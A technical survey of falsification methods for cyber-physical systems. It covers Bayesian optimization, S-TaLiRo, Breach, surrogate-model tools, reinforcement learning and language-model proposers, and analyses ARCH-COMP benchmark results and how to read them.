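When a simulation takes minutes, it pays to spend more computing time on choosing the next input. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the earlier runs and uses it to make that choice. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ of the robustness at every untested input $x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the uncertainty of that estimate. If the vector $y$ holds the robustness values so far, measured from their expected average, then

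$$\mu(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} k(x)$$

The function $k$ gives how strongly the robustness at two inputs should be related, and it normally decreases as the inputs get farther apart. The vector $k(x)$ contains the values of $k$ between $x$ and each earlier input, and the matrix $K$ contains the values between every pair of earlier inputs.

An acquisition function then scores the untested inputs, and the tool simulates the one with the best score. A common choice is the lower confidence bound, $\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$, for which the lowest score is best. Suppose the only run so far was 6 below average, and the standard deviation far from any data is 5. A nearby input with a correlation of 0.8 to that run has an estimate of −4.8 and a standard deviation of 3. A distant, unrelated input has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.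 With $\kappa = 1$, their scores are −7.8 and −5, so the tool simulates the nearby input and continues searching around the known good result. With $\kappa = 3$, the scores are −13.8 and −15, so it explores the distant input instead.

For falsification, any negative robustness value is as good as the lowest. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) therefore used an acquisition function designed to find falsifying points instead of the global minimum.

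The usual choices of $k$ assume that robustness varies smoothly, which is often false for a machine with discrete modes. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) describes a gearbox requirement whose robustness is infinite until the car reaches a certain gear, then jumps to a finite value. Until a run reaches that gear, a Gaussian process has no finite values to fit. Optimization with a Gaussian process also becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows, and the computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs. A variant called TuRBO reduces these problems by fitting separate models to smaller regions.

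### Restarts

Every method has to divide its budget between exploring new regions and refining the best inputs found so far. Simulated annealing controls this balance with its temperature, and Bayesian optimization does so with $\kappa$. A purely local method has to restart from a different point to explore new regions.

SITAR restarts from a random input when it reaches a local minimum or progress becomes slow. Deshmukh and colleagues advise allowing many local steps before a restart if robustness varies smoothly, and few if it jumps or has narrow valleys, because following the slope is then less likely to help. Restarting too early abandons promising starting points, while restarting too late uses up the simulation budget in a region without failures.

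### S-TaLiRo and Ψ-TaLiRo

Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, a Matlab toolbox, in 2011. The user supplies a Simulink model or a Matlab function, the allowed initial conditions and inputs, and a requirement in metric temporal logic. The toolbox returns a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, the run with the lowest robustness. An engineer can examine that run to decide where to search next.

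The S-TaLiRo demonstration uses a building with ten rooms and four heaters that move between them. The search chose 14 numbers: the ten starting temperatures, each between 17 and 18 degrees, and four control points for an input signal. S-TaLiRo found a run with robustness −0.429, in which at least one room's temperature fell below its limit. The first version of the tool offered a Monte Carlo method and ant colony optimization, and later versions added simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method.

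Ψ-TaLiRo, also written PSY-TaLiRo, is the Python version. Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (*PSY-TaLiRo*, 2021) built it from interchangeable parts, so a user can replace the optimizer or monitor without changing the rest of the test. The system under test can be any program that accepts inputs and returns a timed trajectory. The developers connected it to PX4, a commercial-grade autopilot for small aircraft, and tested requirements such as staying out of forbidden zones. The user can set the search to stop at the first negative value or to keep looking for the worst violation within the budget.

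The *Ψ-TaLiRo* page on PyPI lists three monitors (RTAMT, TLTk and Py-TaLiRo) and two built-in optimizers, uniform random sampling and dual annealing, a variant of simulated annealing. For the ARCH competition, the developers use a separate Bayesian optimizer, which starts with 100 samples and then chooses inputs one at a time. It searches for violations of all of a model's requirements at once, using 1,500 simulations in total rather than 1,500 per requirement. The 2026 competition report reuses the tool's 2025 results.

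Two of the 2026 entrants, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, build on S-TaLiRo, which was not itself entered. ARIsTEO runs S-TaLiRo's search on a surrogate model, which approximates the simulator and takes less compute to run.

### Breach

Breach is a toolbox for Matlab and Simulink. Verimag's *Breach* page lists monitoring of STL requirements, test generation and falsification among the toolbox's functions. In 2011 Annapureddy and colleagues noted that Breach could not yet falsify requirements for arbitrary Simulink models, but it now can. An engineer can build inputs from shapes such as constant steps, straight lines and pulses.

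*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes how Breach divided its simulation budget in that year's competition. Breach first tried up to 64 corner inputs, whose control points all have extreme values. It then used quasi-random samples, which cover the space more evenly than random ones, to bring the total to 100 simulations. Finally, it ran Nelder-Mead from the most promising of these samples.

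Breach tests the corners first because extreme inputs break many requirements. Full throttle, for example, breaks AT1. With ten numbers there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners, so 64 simulations cover only a sixteenth of them. If Breach consistently finds a counterexample within the first 100 simulations, the requirement is probably easy to break, and optimization played no part in finding the counterexample.

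Breach did not enter the 2026 competition under its own name either. ForeSee builds on it, and another entrant, FlexiFal, uses it to compute robustness.

### Gradients through a neural controller

All of these optimizers treat the system as a black box. A gray-box search uses some information about the system's internals. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, use linearizations, which are local straight-line approximations of how the closed loop responds to small changes. Simulink can compute these from the block diagram, including the blocks of a neural controller. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) uses "gray-box" differently, to mean a known plant with an unknown controller.

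Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method begins with an ordinary simulation. The monitor finds the critical time $t_*$ and the point $z_*$ that the state would have to reach at that time to violate the requirement. The aim is then to reduce the distance

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert x(t_*) - z_* \rVert^2$$

The matrix $A(t)$ describes how a small change in the state $x$ affects the state's rate of change, and $B(t)$ describes the same for the input $w$. The method works backward from the critical time:

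$$\lambda(t_*) = x(t_*) - z_*, \qquad \dot\lambda(t) = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda(t), \qquad \delta w(t) = -B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t)$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ measures how much a small push to the state at time $t$ would change the final distance, and $\delta w(t)$ is the direction in which to change the input at that time. For the system $\dot x = -x + w$, $\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ for each second back from the critical time, so a change made one second earlier gets 37% of the weight. The method adds a small multiple of $\delta w$ to the input, clips the result to the allowed range and simulates again.

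The gray-box method uses one backward pass to find a direction in which to change the whole input signal. A black-box search that estimates a gradient by varying $k$ numbers one at a time needs $k + 1$ simulations, or eleven for AT1. The gray-box method also needs no control points, because it can change the signal at any moment.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested it on a steam condenser, which has since become one of the standard problems of the ARCH competition. A recurrent neural network, a network with memory, controls the condenser. The search may vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. They ran each method 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run:

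| Search method | Runs with a counterexample | Average simulations | Average lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

The simulation counts don't include the work of computing linearizations, but the combined methods were also faster in wall-clock time, taking 13 to 16 seconds. Starting from three different constant inputs, gradient steps alone reduced the robustness from around 0.2 to about 0.0003 but stopped just short of a violation. The method therefore needs the global search to find good starting points.

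It also needs a network with smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent. The widely used ReLU function is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. Yaghoubi and Fainekos leave ReLU networks to future work.

### The shape of the input

The condenser's counterexample switched back and forth between the highest and lowest allowed steam flow. Such a signal is hard to build from a few evenly spaced control points but easy to describe as a pulse with a period, width, delay, high value and low value. This suggested that a search over pulses could find the failure without gradients. In the 2021 competition, Breach used pulses with a variable period and delay and broke the condenser requirement in 48 of 50 attempts. Part of the advantage of gray-box search is therefore that nobody has to guess the signal's shape beforehand.

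Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, compared pulses with sine waves and piecewise signals on 44 requirements. They gave each input signal one, three or five adjustable numbers, which for piecewise signals included the times at which the signal changes. For each requirement, they made five attempts of up to 1,000 simulations with every combination of signal type, number count and optimizer. Only five-number pulses with the TuRBO optimizer broke all 44 requirements at least once, and they succeeded in 209 of 220 attempts.

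Most of the requirements were easy to falsify. Pulses with one adjustable number falsified 33 of the 44 with every search method the researchers used. Step signals with three adjustable numbers falsified 40, using a method that only alternates between corners of the search space and random samples. The choice of signal and optimizer mattered much more for three hard requirements. The table gives TuRBO's successes in five attempts, with the average number of simulations per success in parentheses.

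| Requirement | Pulse, 1 number | Pulse, 3 | Pulse, 5 | Steps, 3 | Steps, 5 | Straight lines, 3 | Straight lines, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser: pressure range | 0 | 5 (126) | 3 (432) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gearbox: a timed sequence of gears | 0 | 0 | 5 (183) | 5 (131) | 5 (172) | 5 (212) | 5 (103) |
| Line of five cars: distance between the last two | 5 (47) | 5 (216) | 3 (457) | 0 | 0 | 5 (148) | 5 (454) |

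For the cars, each extra parameter in the pulse made the search slower, even though the larger space still contains the inputs that worked before. For the gearbox, pulses needed all five parameters. Which parameters vary also matters. In this comparison, the one-parameter pulse had a fixed period and an adjustable width, and it never violated the condenser requirement. An earlier study by the same group had succeeded by varying only the period.

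The choice of optimizer also mattered on the condenser. With three-number pulses, TuRBO succeeded in all five attempts, and πBO, another Bayesian method, succeeded in one. The corner-and-random method and a line search that favors extreme values failed in every attempt.

Ramezani and colleagues also measured how much of the space of possible signals each shape covers. Sine waves covered the most, both over time and across frequencies, but they never broke the condenser or car requirements with any of the four search methods. The researchers attribute this to sine waves being too regular, since the signals that break requirements typically contain sudden jumps.

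## Searching with learned models and language models

Bayesian optimization learns how robustness depends on the input. Other tools use past runs to learn how the system itself behaves, then search this surrogate model instead of the simulator. This is most useful when the simulator is slow. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day of operation. At that speed, 1,500 simulations would take nearly three months.

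### Fit, search, check, refit

Menghi and colleagues' tool, ARIsTEO, works in a loop:

1. Simulate the real model a few times and fit a surrogate to the inputs and outputs.
2. Search the surrogate for a violation with S-TaLiRo. Each surrogate run is cheap, so this search can be long.
3. Simulate the real model with the input found. If the input violates the requirement there too, report it.
4. Otherwise the violation was spurious. Refit the surrogate using the new run and go back to step 2.

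Each round needs only one real simulation, so a spurious violation wastes little simulation time, and the result corrects the surrogate where it was wrong. The opposite error is harder to notice, because if the surrogate predicts safe behavior at an input where the real machine fails, nothing directs the search to that input.

ARIsTEO builds its surrogate by system identification, the standard engineering method of fitting equations to measured inputs and outputs. For the 2026 competition, its developers used a very simple form. With one input $u$ and one output $y$, it is

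$$y_t = a_1 y_{t-1} + a_2 y_{t-2} + b_1 u_{t-2} + b_2 u_{t-3}$$

This equation has only four numbers to fit, so a single simulation was enough to start. But the equation is linear, and changing gear makes a gearbox's behavior nonlinear.

In the satellite study, the search chose the temperatures of four components, with 16 control points each. One requirement was that the satellite never point more than 2 degrees away from its target. ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements in both versions of the model, in four hours each on average. S-TaLiRo on its own found none in four hours, but each simulation took 84 minutes, so it had time for only about three runs. ARIsTEO's advantage was smaller on five public models, where it found 24% more violations and took 31% less time.

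### Other surrogates: FlexiFal and FReaK

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, which offers two kinds of surrogate. Its NNFal method trains a neural network to predict the machine's state at any time from the starting state and the control points. For the gearbox model, this took ten million data points and four hours of training. NNFal then looks for an input whose predicted state is forbidden, using adversarial attacks, which are algorithms for finding inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. If the result is spurious, NNFal excludes only that input and searches again without retraining the network, which is probably just as wrong about nearby inputs.

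FlexiFal's other method, DTFal, fits a decision tree that predicts robustness directly. Each branch of the tree compares one control point with a threshold, and each leaf holds the average robustness of the runs that end there. DTFal picks a leaf with negative robustness or, if there is none, the leaf closest to zero, and collects the conditions that lead to it. For AT1, these might be a first throttle value above 90, a second above 85 and a first brake value below 20. DTFal then simulates random inputs that meet the conditions, and refits the tree if none of them violates the requirement. Because the conditions describe a region of inputs, finding more than 50 counterexamples usually takes little longer than finding one.

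Kundu and colleagues tried both methods on 37 requirements. DTFal falsified 33 and NNFal falsified 14. NNFal could not handle 13 of the 23 it missed, because it accepts only requirements that forbid certain states. DTFal generally needs more simulations than competing tools because it has to collect data before it can fit a useful tree.

FReaK uses a linear surrogate, as ARIsTEO does, but fits it to functions of the state, called observables, as well as the state itself. This idea comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Suppose a system follows

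$$x_{k+1} = a x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} = b y_k + c x_k^2$$

The $x^2$ term makes the system nonlinear. Adding $z = x^2$ as a third variable gives $z_{k+1} = a^2 z_k$ and $y_{k+1} = b y_k + c z_k$, so all three equations are linear. For most real systems, no short list of observables works exactly, so FReaK fits an approximation with at most 20 observables.

A linear model allows a more thorough search. As Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, FReaK computes the surrogate's reachable set, every state the allowed inputs can lead to. It then writes the requirement as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables encode choices in the requirement, such as which half of an "or" holds. The solver returns the least robust trajectory in the reachable set. FReaK then simulates that trajectory's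 input on the real machine and refits the surrogate if necessary.

In the 2025 competition, FReaK falsified AT1 in all ten attempts, after 4.8 simulations on average, while ARIsTEO failed in all ten. FReaK has a richer surrogate and a more exact search than ARIsTEO, so this result doesn't show which difference matters more.

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) proposes learning equations of motion as a surrogate that a gradient-based search can use. According to the paper, existing tools either do not model the full nonlinear dynamics explicitly or do not provide usable gradients. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) uses short programs that implement linear controllers as surrogates for a learned controller.

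### Learning an automaton: FalCAuN

Masaki Waga introduced FalCAuN in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020). Its surrogate is a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that assigns a next state and an output symbol to each combination of state and input symbol.

FalCAuN discretizes the signals to get symbols. For the gearbox in the 2026 competition, it could choose a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 and a brake of 0 or 325 every two seconds, which makes six input symbols. For AT1, the output only needs to record whether the speed is above or below 120. Ten choices in a row allow $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, input sequences. FalCAuN simulates some of them and builds an automaton that reproduces the results. A model checker, a program that examines all possible paths through an automaton, then looks for a path that violates the requirement. FalCAuN tests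 that path on the simulator and corrects the automaton if the outputs differ. It can also reuse the automaton for other requirements on the same model.

Because of discretization, FalCAuN can miss what happens between control points, and the competition's organizer could not confirm some of the violations it reported. It also cannot handle requirements with very short time limits, such as 0.05 seconds, because the control points would have to be equally close together.

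### Reinforcement learning: CRLFal

The tools above choose a whole input signal before each run. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead uses a learning program to choose the signal during the run. At each time step, the program observes the machine's output, picks the next input value and receives a reward computed from the requirement. Over many runs, it learns which inputs tend to lead toward a violation.

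Robustness makes a poor reward for single steps because it depends on the worst moment so far. Suppose a car under AT1 reaches 110, slows to 60 and speeds up again to 100. The lowest margin stays at 10 after the car reaches 110, so the learner can't tell from the reward that slowing down was a mistake or that speeding up again helped. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) call this masking in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. They propose measuring, at each instant, how far the current signal value is from contributing to a violation. For the car, this distance goes from 10 to 60 and back to 20.

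CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, uses such causal information as its reward. One neural network picks the next input, and another estimates how much total reward it will bring. Khandait and colleagues report that CRLFal falsified AT1 in all ten attempts, using about 31 simulations on average from a budget of only 100 per attempt. However, it starts each campaign with no information about how inputs such as the throttle affect the system.

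### Language models as proposers

LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, replaces the numerical optimizer with a large language model to use what the model learned about components such as throttles from its training text. The rest of the loop is standard. The program sends the model a prompt, the model returns one list of control-point values, and the simulator and monitor compute the robustness. If the robustness is positive, the program adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, keeping only the ten most recent runs. The language model does not change during a campaign.

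LLM-Falsifier builds on Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), in which a language model proposes several solutions at a time and the prompt keeps only the best ones. LLM-Falsifier generates proposals one at a time because each requires a simulation. It needs no initial runs, so even the first input comes from the language model.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared four prompts, each adding to the one before:

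- MP1 lists the inputs by number, with their ranges, and gives only the robustness of each past run.
- MP2 adds the STL formula and the names of the signals, so that "dimension 1" becomes the throttle level at time 0. A parser takes the input names from the Simulink file.
- MP3 adds the values of the output signals at the times of the control points.
- MP4 adds the critical time and the signal values at that time.

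### Results of LLM-Falsifier

The main experiment used MP4 with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 competition requirements, with ten attempts at each. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked tools by how many attempts succeeded, then by the average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. LLM-Falsifier falsified six of those 14, including AT1, on the first simulation in every attempt.

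In the researchers' own results, FReaK also broke the F-16 requirement in one simulation every time. This is a counterexample to their view that such first-try success is essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimizer, which has no information before its first run.

LLM-Falsifier found no violations of four requirements: AT51, AT54, the steam condenser's pressure range, and a wider-tolerance version of the magnet controller's requirement. On the standard magnet requirement, it found a violation in one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations, while random sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 39.

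To save money, the researchers stopped each attempt at 100 simulations, while the other tools had up to 1,500. A higher limit might have turned some failures into successes. But their tool would still trail random sampling on the magnet, where about half of the random attempts needed fewer than 30 simulations, and FReaK on AT54, which FReaK falsified after 2.4 simulations on average.

AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, and AT54 requires the same for fourth gear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the difficulty of falsifying these requirements to the plateaus in robustness that discrete gears cause. This can be only part of the explanation, because LLM-Falsifier quickly found violations of the same requirement for second and third gear. Random sampling did too, so finding such violations doesn't require a guided search.

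### GLLMPro

Another language-model tool, GLLMPro, entered the 2026 competition. It prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time. A filter removes proposals that are malformed, out of range or already tested, and these don't count toward the limit of 1,500 simulations. For each proposal, GPT-5 also outputs a short reason and the earlier test that the proposal builds on. Engineers can use this record to see whether the search mostly explored new regions or refined earlier tests.

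GLLMPro's inputs were step signals in a format fixed by the competition. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran their experiments outside the competition but used its other format, in which each team chooses how to build its signals. They built smooth curves. The table compares each tool with random sampling in the same format. It gives the number of successes in ten attempts, with the average number of simulations per success in parentheses.

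| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier, free format | Random, free format | GLLMPro, steps | Random, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 10 (1) | 0 | 10 (1) | 0 |
| AT2: engine speed limit | 10 (1) | 10 (8) | 10 (1) | 10 (19) |
| AT51: first gear for 2.5 seconds | 0 | 1 (923) | 10 (36) | 10 (21) |
| AT54: fourth gear for 2.5 seconds | 0 | 3 (932) | 10 (161) | 10 (48) |
| Magnet, standard tolerance | 1 (97) | 10 (39) | 10 (158) | 10 (277) |
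| Magnet, wider tolerance | 0 | 0 | 10 (170) | 4 (358) |

The two gear requirements are much easier to break with step inputs, even for random sampling, so LLM-Falsifier's smooth curves probably contributed to its failures there. But GLLMPro took longer than random sampling on both, which suggests that the language model's knowledge did not help with gear changes. On the magnet, GLLMPro did better than random sampling, but at least half of its attempts at the standard requirement needed more than 100 simulations.

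### Physics, memory or the obvious guess

The successes have at least three possible explanations. The language model may infer how the machine behaves, recall a well-known test problem, or simply try extreme inputs, which break many requirements. The comparison of prompts helps to separate these explanations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran it with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, again with a limit of 100 simulations. The table shows five of the 21 requirements in the same format as the last one.

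| Requirement | MP1: numbers only | MP2: adds names and formula | MP3: adds outputs | MP4: adds critical time | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) | 0 |
| AT6a: speed limit at low engine speed | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (74.4) |
| CC1: maximum gap between the last two of five cars | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (10.4) |
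| CC5: a timed condition on the gaps between cars | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) | 10 (28.5) |
| NNx: three conditions on the magnet's position | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |

NNx is the clearest case of a lucky or obvious guess. With MP1, the language model had only numbered inputs and their ranges, without signal names, the formula or earlier runs. It still violated the requirement in the first simulation every time, so neither knowledge of the physics nor memory of the problem can explain its success.

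For AT1 and CC1, names made a large difference. Extreme inputs alone would not have been enough for AT1, because with straight lines between the control points, six of the ten values matter, and only about one in $2^6 = 64$ combinations of extremes breaks it. The names indicate which extremes to choose. When the researchers gave the AT1 prompt to gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose reasoning they could read, it wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." This is correct, but it is common knowledge among drivers. The study has no baseline that tries extreme inputs first, as Breach does, so it is unclear how much a language model adds on such easy requirements.

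AT6a provides better evidence that the language model does more than make a good first guess. To break this requirement, the car must gain speed quickly while the engine speed stays low, so flooring the pedal fails. The developers of ATheNA studied the car model to write search hints for their tool, and they aim for an average throttle of 45%. Giving the language model names and the formula helped only a little, but giving it the output values and the critical time reduced the average from 34 simulations to 10. The language model was apparently using the results of earlier runs to adjust its inputs. With gpt-5-mini, the average was 3.3 simulations, compared with 7.4 for FReaK.

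On CC5, the small model did best when the prompt gave only numbers, and adding names and the formula halved its success rate. The larger gpt-5-mini, with more reasoning, succeeded in all ten attempts with the full prompt. It also falsified CCx, which requires all five cars to keep their distance, in all ten attempts, compared with one for gpt-5-nano and none for gpt-oss-20b. Because both the model and the amount of reasoning changed, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

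Memorization is the hardest explanation to rule out. The gearbox model and its requirements have been public since 2015, and the language models' training data probably includes papers about them. Adding the names "throttle" and "speed" could therefore help a model recall the published problem as well as interpret the signals. The failures on AT51 and AT54 count against simple recall, because these requirements come from the same public collection as AT1. A better test would use an unpublished system or give the signals misleading names. The competition's synthetic models, whose outputs have names such as $b$, would also be useful, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not include them.

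The researchers acknowledge that their method works best when signal names have physical meaning. They also caution that the reasoning they could read came from gpt-oss-20b, so it is not direct evidence of how gpt-5-mini reached the main results.

Using fewer simulations does not necessarily make a campaign faster or cheaper. On the gearbox, one round with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average, and the whole evaluation cost about 100 dollars in fees. If a simulation takes one second, a conventional optimizer could try dozens of inputs in those 82 seconds. The delay would hardly matter for the satellite model, whose simulations take 84 minutes.

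## How the search tools compare

Developers usually compare their tool with others on problems they chose themselves. The falsification category of the yearly ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) competition gives them a shared set of models and requirements.

### The rules

The participants agree on the problems beforehand. Khandait and colleagues list eight tools for 2026: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. Because most of the methods involve chance, each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organizers report how many attempts succeeded and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful ones. They do not compare running times because the teams use different computers and versions of Simulink.

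The results also include uniform random sampling as a baseline, which helps to separate good searches from easy problems.

Input signals come in two formats, free and fixed. In the free format, each team can choose any reasonable signals that don't rely on knowledge of the solution. The participants judge this by common sense. The fixed format prescribes step signals. In the gearbox model, for example, the throttle and brake may change at most every five seconds. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*, note that the fixed format makes results easier to compare but tests only the optimizer in optimization-based tools, so teams get no credit for choosing signal shapes well.

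### The problems with neural networks

Three of the model families contain neural networks. In the magnet problem, the input is a commanded height between 1 and 3, and a neural controller must move the magnet to that height. A run lasts 40 seconds, and in the fixed format the command takes three values in sequence. The tolerance is $0.005 + 0.03\,|Ref|$, where $Ref$ is the commanded height, so at a height of 2 the magnet may be off by 0.065. Whenever the error is larger, the magnet must return to within the tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. A version that is easier for the controller replaces 0.03 with 0.04.

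Under a third magnet requirement, NNx, the command stays close to 2 and the magnet must, among other things, rise above 3.2 in the first second. Few engineers would ask for such an overshoot, and a magnet that reached its target without overshooting would violate NNx.

In the steam-condenser problem, a recurrent network must keep the pressure within a narrow range. No tool broke this requirement in 2026, but three did in the free format in 2021: Breach with pulses, S-TaLiRo with gradients, and zlscheck, which computes gradients through models that its developers had rewritten by hand in another language. FReaK broke it in all ten attempts in 2025. None of these four tools entered in 2026. In the fixed format, which uses 20 equal steps, no tool broke the requirement in 2021, 2025 or 2026.

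The five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, joined the competition in 2025. In these models, the network is the whole system under test instead of a controller attached to a physical model. The program FalBenchGen generates each one by training a network on input and output signals that satisfy a chosen STL formula. The models have one or two inputs, which may change at most every six seconds in a 24-second run, so a search has at most eight numbers to choose. Even so, no entrant has found a counterexample to SB2's requirement that at every moment the output either exceeds 90 or drops below 50 within six seconds. The competition results alone don't show whether one exists.

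### Results

The table gives 2026 results in the fixed format. Each entry is the number of successes in ten attempts, with the mean number of simulations per success in parentheses. A dash means no result. FalCAuN is missing because it does not support this format.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
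| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | – | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| AT2: engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 10 (64) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| AT6b: speed below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (265) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| AFC33: small air-fuel error at high throttle | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 (170) | 10 (1) | – | 0 |
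| Magnet, standard tolerance | 10 (277) | 10 (129) | 10 (53) | – | – | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
| Magnet, wider tolerance | 4 (358) | 1 (305) | – | – | – | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
| CC4: a timed gap between the last two of five cars | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | – | 8 (523) | – | 1 (1,387) |

AT2 is easy to falsify by random sampling. The mean of 19 simulations implies that about one random input in 19 violates it, and in the free format the mean was only 7.6. Five of the seven search tools needed more simulations than random sampling, though ARIsTEO and CRLFal needed only two or three more. Success on AT2 is therefore weak evidence that a search method works.

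By contrast, random sampling never broke AT1 in 15,000 simulations in either format. Full throttle without braking exceeds the speed limit by only 0.2 miles per hour, so an input must be almost exactly that extreme to break the requirement. GLLMPro tries the extreme immediately, while a method that makes random changes rarely reaches it.

Random sampling did well overall. In the fixed format, it succeeded in all ten attempts at 15 of the 24 requirements outside the synthetic set and never succeeded at five others. On AT6b, it was more reliable than four of the search tools. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* had already reported in 2018 that random sampling needed only about twice as many simulations as CMA-ES on gearbox requirements.

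ForeSee falsified AFC33 on the first simulation in every attempt, before it had any robustness values to learn from, so its search contributed nothing to the result. Either ForeSee starts from an input that happens to fail, or its set-up differs from that of the other tools.

### Why there is no winner

Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage and advise engineers to choose according to their needs. The tools work very differently, and several have results for only some of the problems. The rules allow this because setting up a tool can take a long time. Kundu and colleagues, who develop FlexiFal, likewise find it hard to choose a metric and judge which tool is best.

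In 2025, FReaK was the best competition entrant in the free format on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared, but its lead depended partly on the format. In the 2025 results of Khandait and colleagues, FReaK broke AT54, the fourth-gear requirement, after an average of 2.4 simulations in the free format and 103 in the fixed format, where random sampling needed 48. The format mattered even more for Breach in 2021. It broke AT1 in all 50 attempts when it chose its own signals, after 11 simulations on average, and in none with the prescribed steps.

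### How to read the scores

The mean number of simulations leaves out failed attempts, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. On the standard magnet requirement in the free format, ARIsTEO averaged 25 simulations and random sampling averaged 39. But ARIsTEO succeeded in only three of its ten attempts. If the other seven each used the full 1,500 simulations, it ran about 3,500 simulations per counterexample.

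In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2023) propose comparing tools by survival analysis instead. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In falsification, it treats a failed attempt as one that lasted at least 1,500 simulations, so the comparison still includes failures.

Some published means don't follow the rule. Ψ-TaLiRo falsified CC4 only once, yet its entry has a mean of 1,387 and a median of 1,500. The two would be equal if they covered only the successful run, so the entry probably includes failed attempts. FlexiFal's 2025 means on three synthetic models were 4,000 to 7,000, far above the limit.

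Some zeros in the free-format results reflect missing tests, not failures. The results list zero successes for random sampling on NNx and on the wider magnet tolerance, but according to the 2025 report, nobody assessed random sampling on these two, on the F-16 or on the condenser in that format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison repeats the zeros. In the fixed format, random sampling falsified NNx in eight of ten attempts, so NNx is much easier to falsify than the zero suggests.

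Chance can also strongly affect results from only ten attempts. A tool that succeeds in eight of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Other differences are too large to be due to chance. ARIsTEO broke AT6c, a requirement related to AT6b, in all ten free-format attempts in 2025 and in none in 2026. Its developers describe the same settings in both years, so something that the reports do not record must have changed.

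The tools also had different amounts of help and different budgets:

- ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a separate hint for each requirement. For AT51 and AT54 the tool followed only the hint and ignored robustness. For AT1 the hint is to keep the throttle high and the brake low, which almost gives away the answer, yet ATheNA failed in all 20 attempts across the two formats.
- FlexiFal's developers chose two of its settings by trial and error, looking for the smallest values that still led to success. The published means don't include the simulations spent on this tuning.
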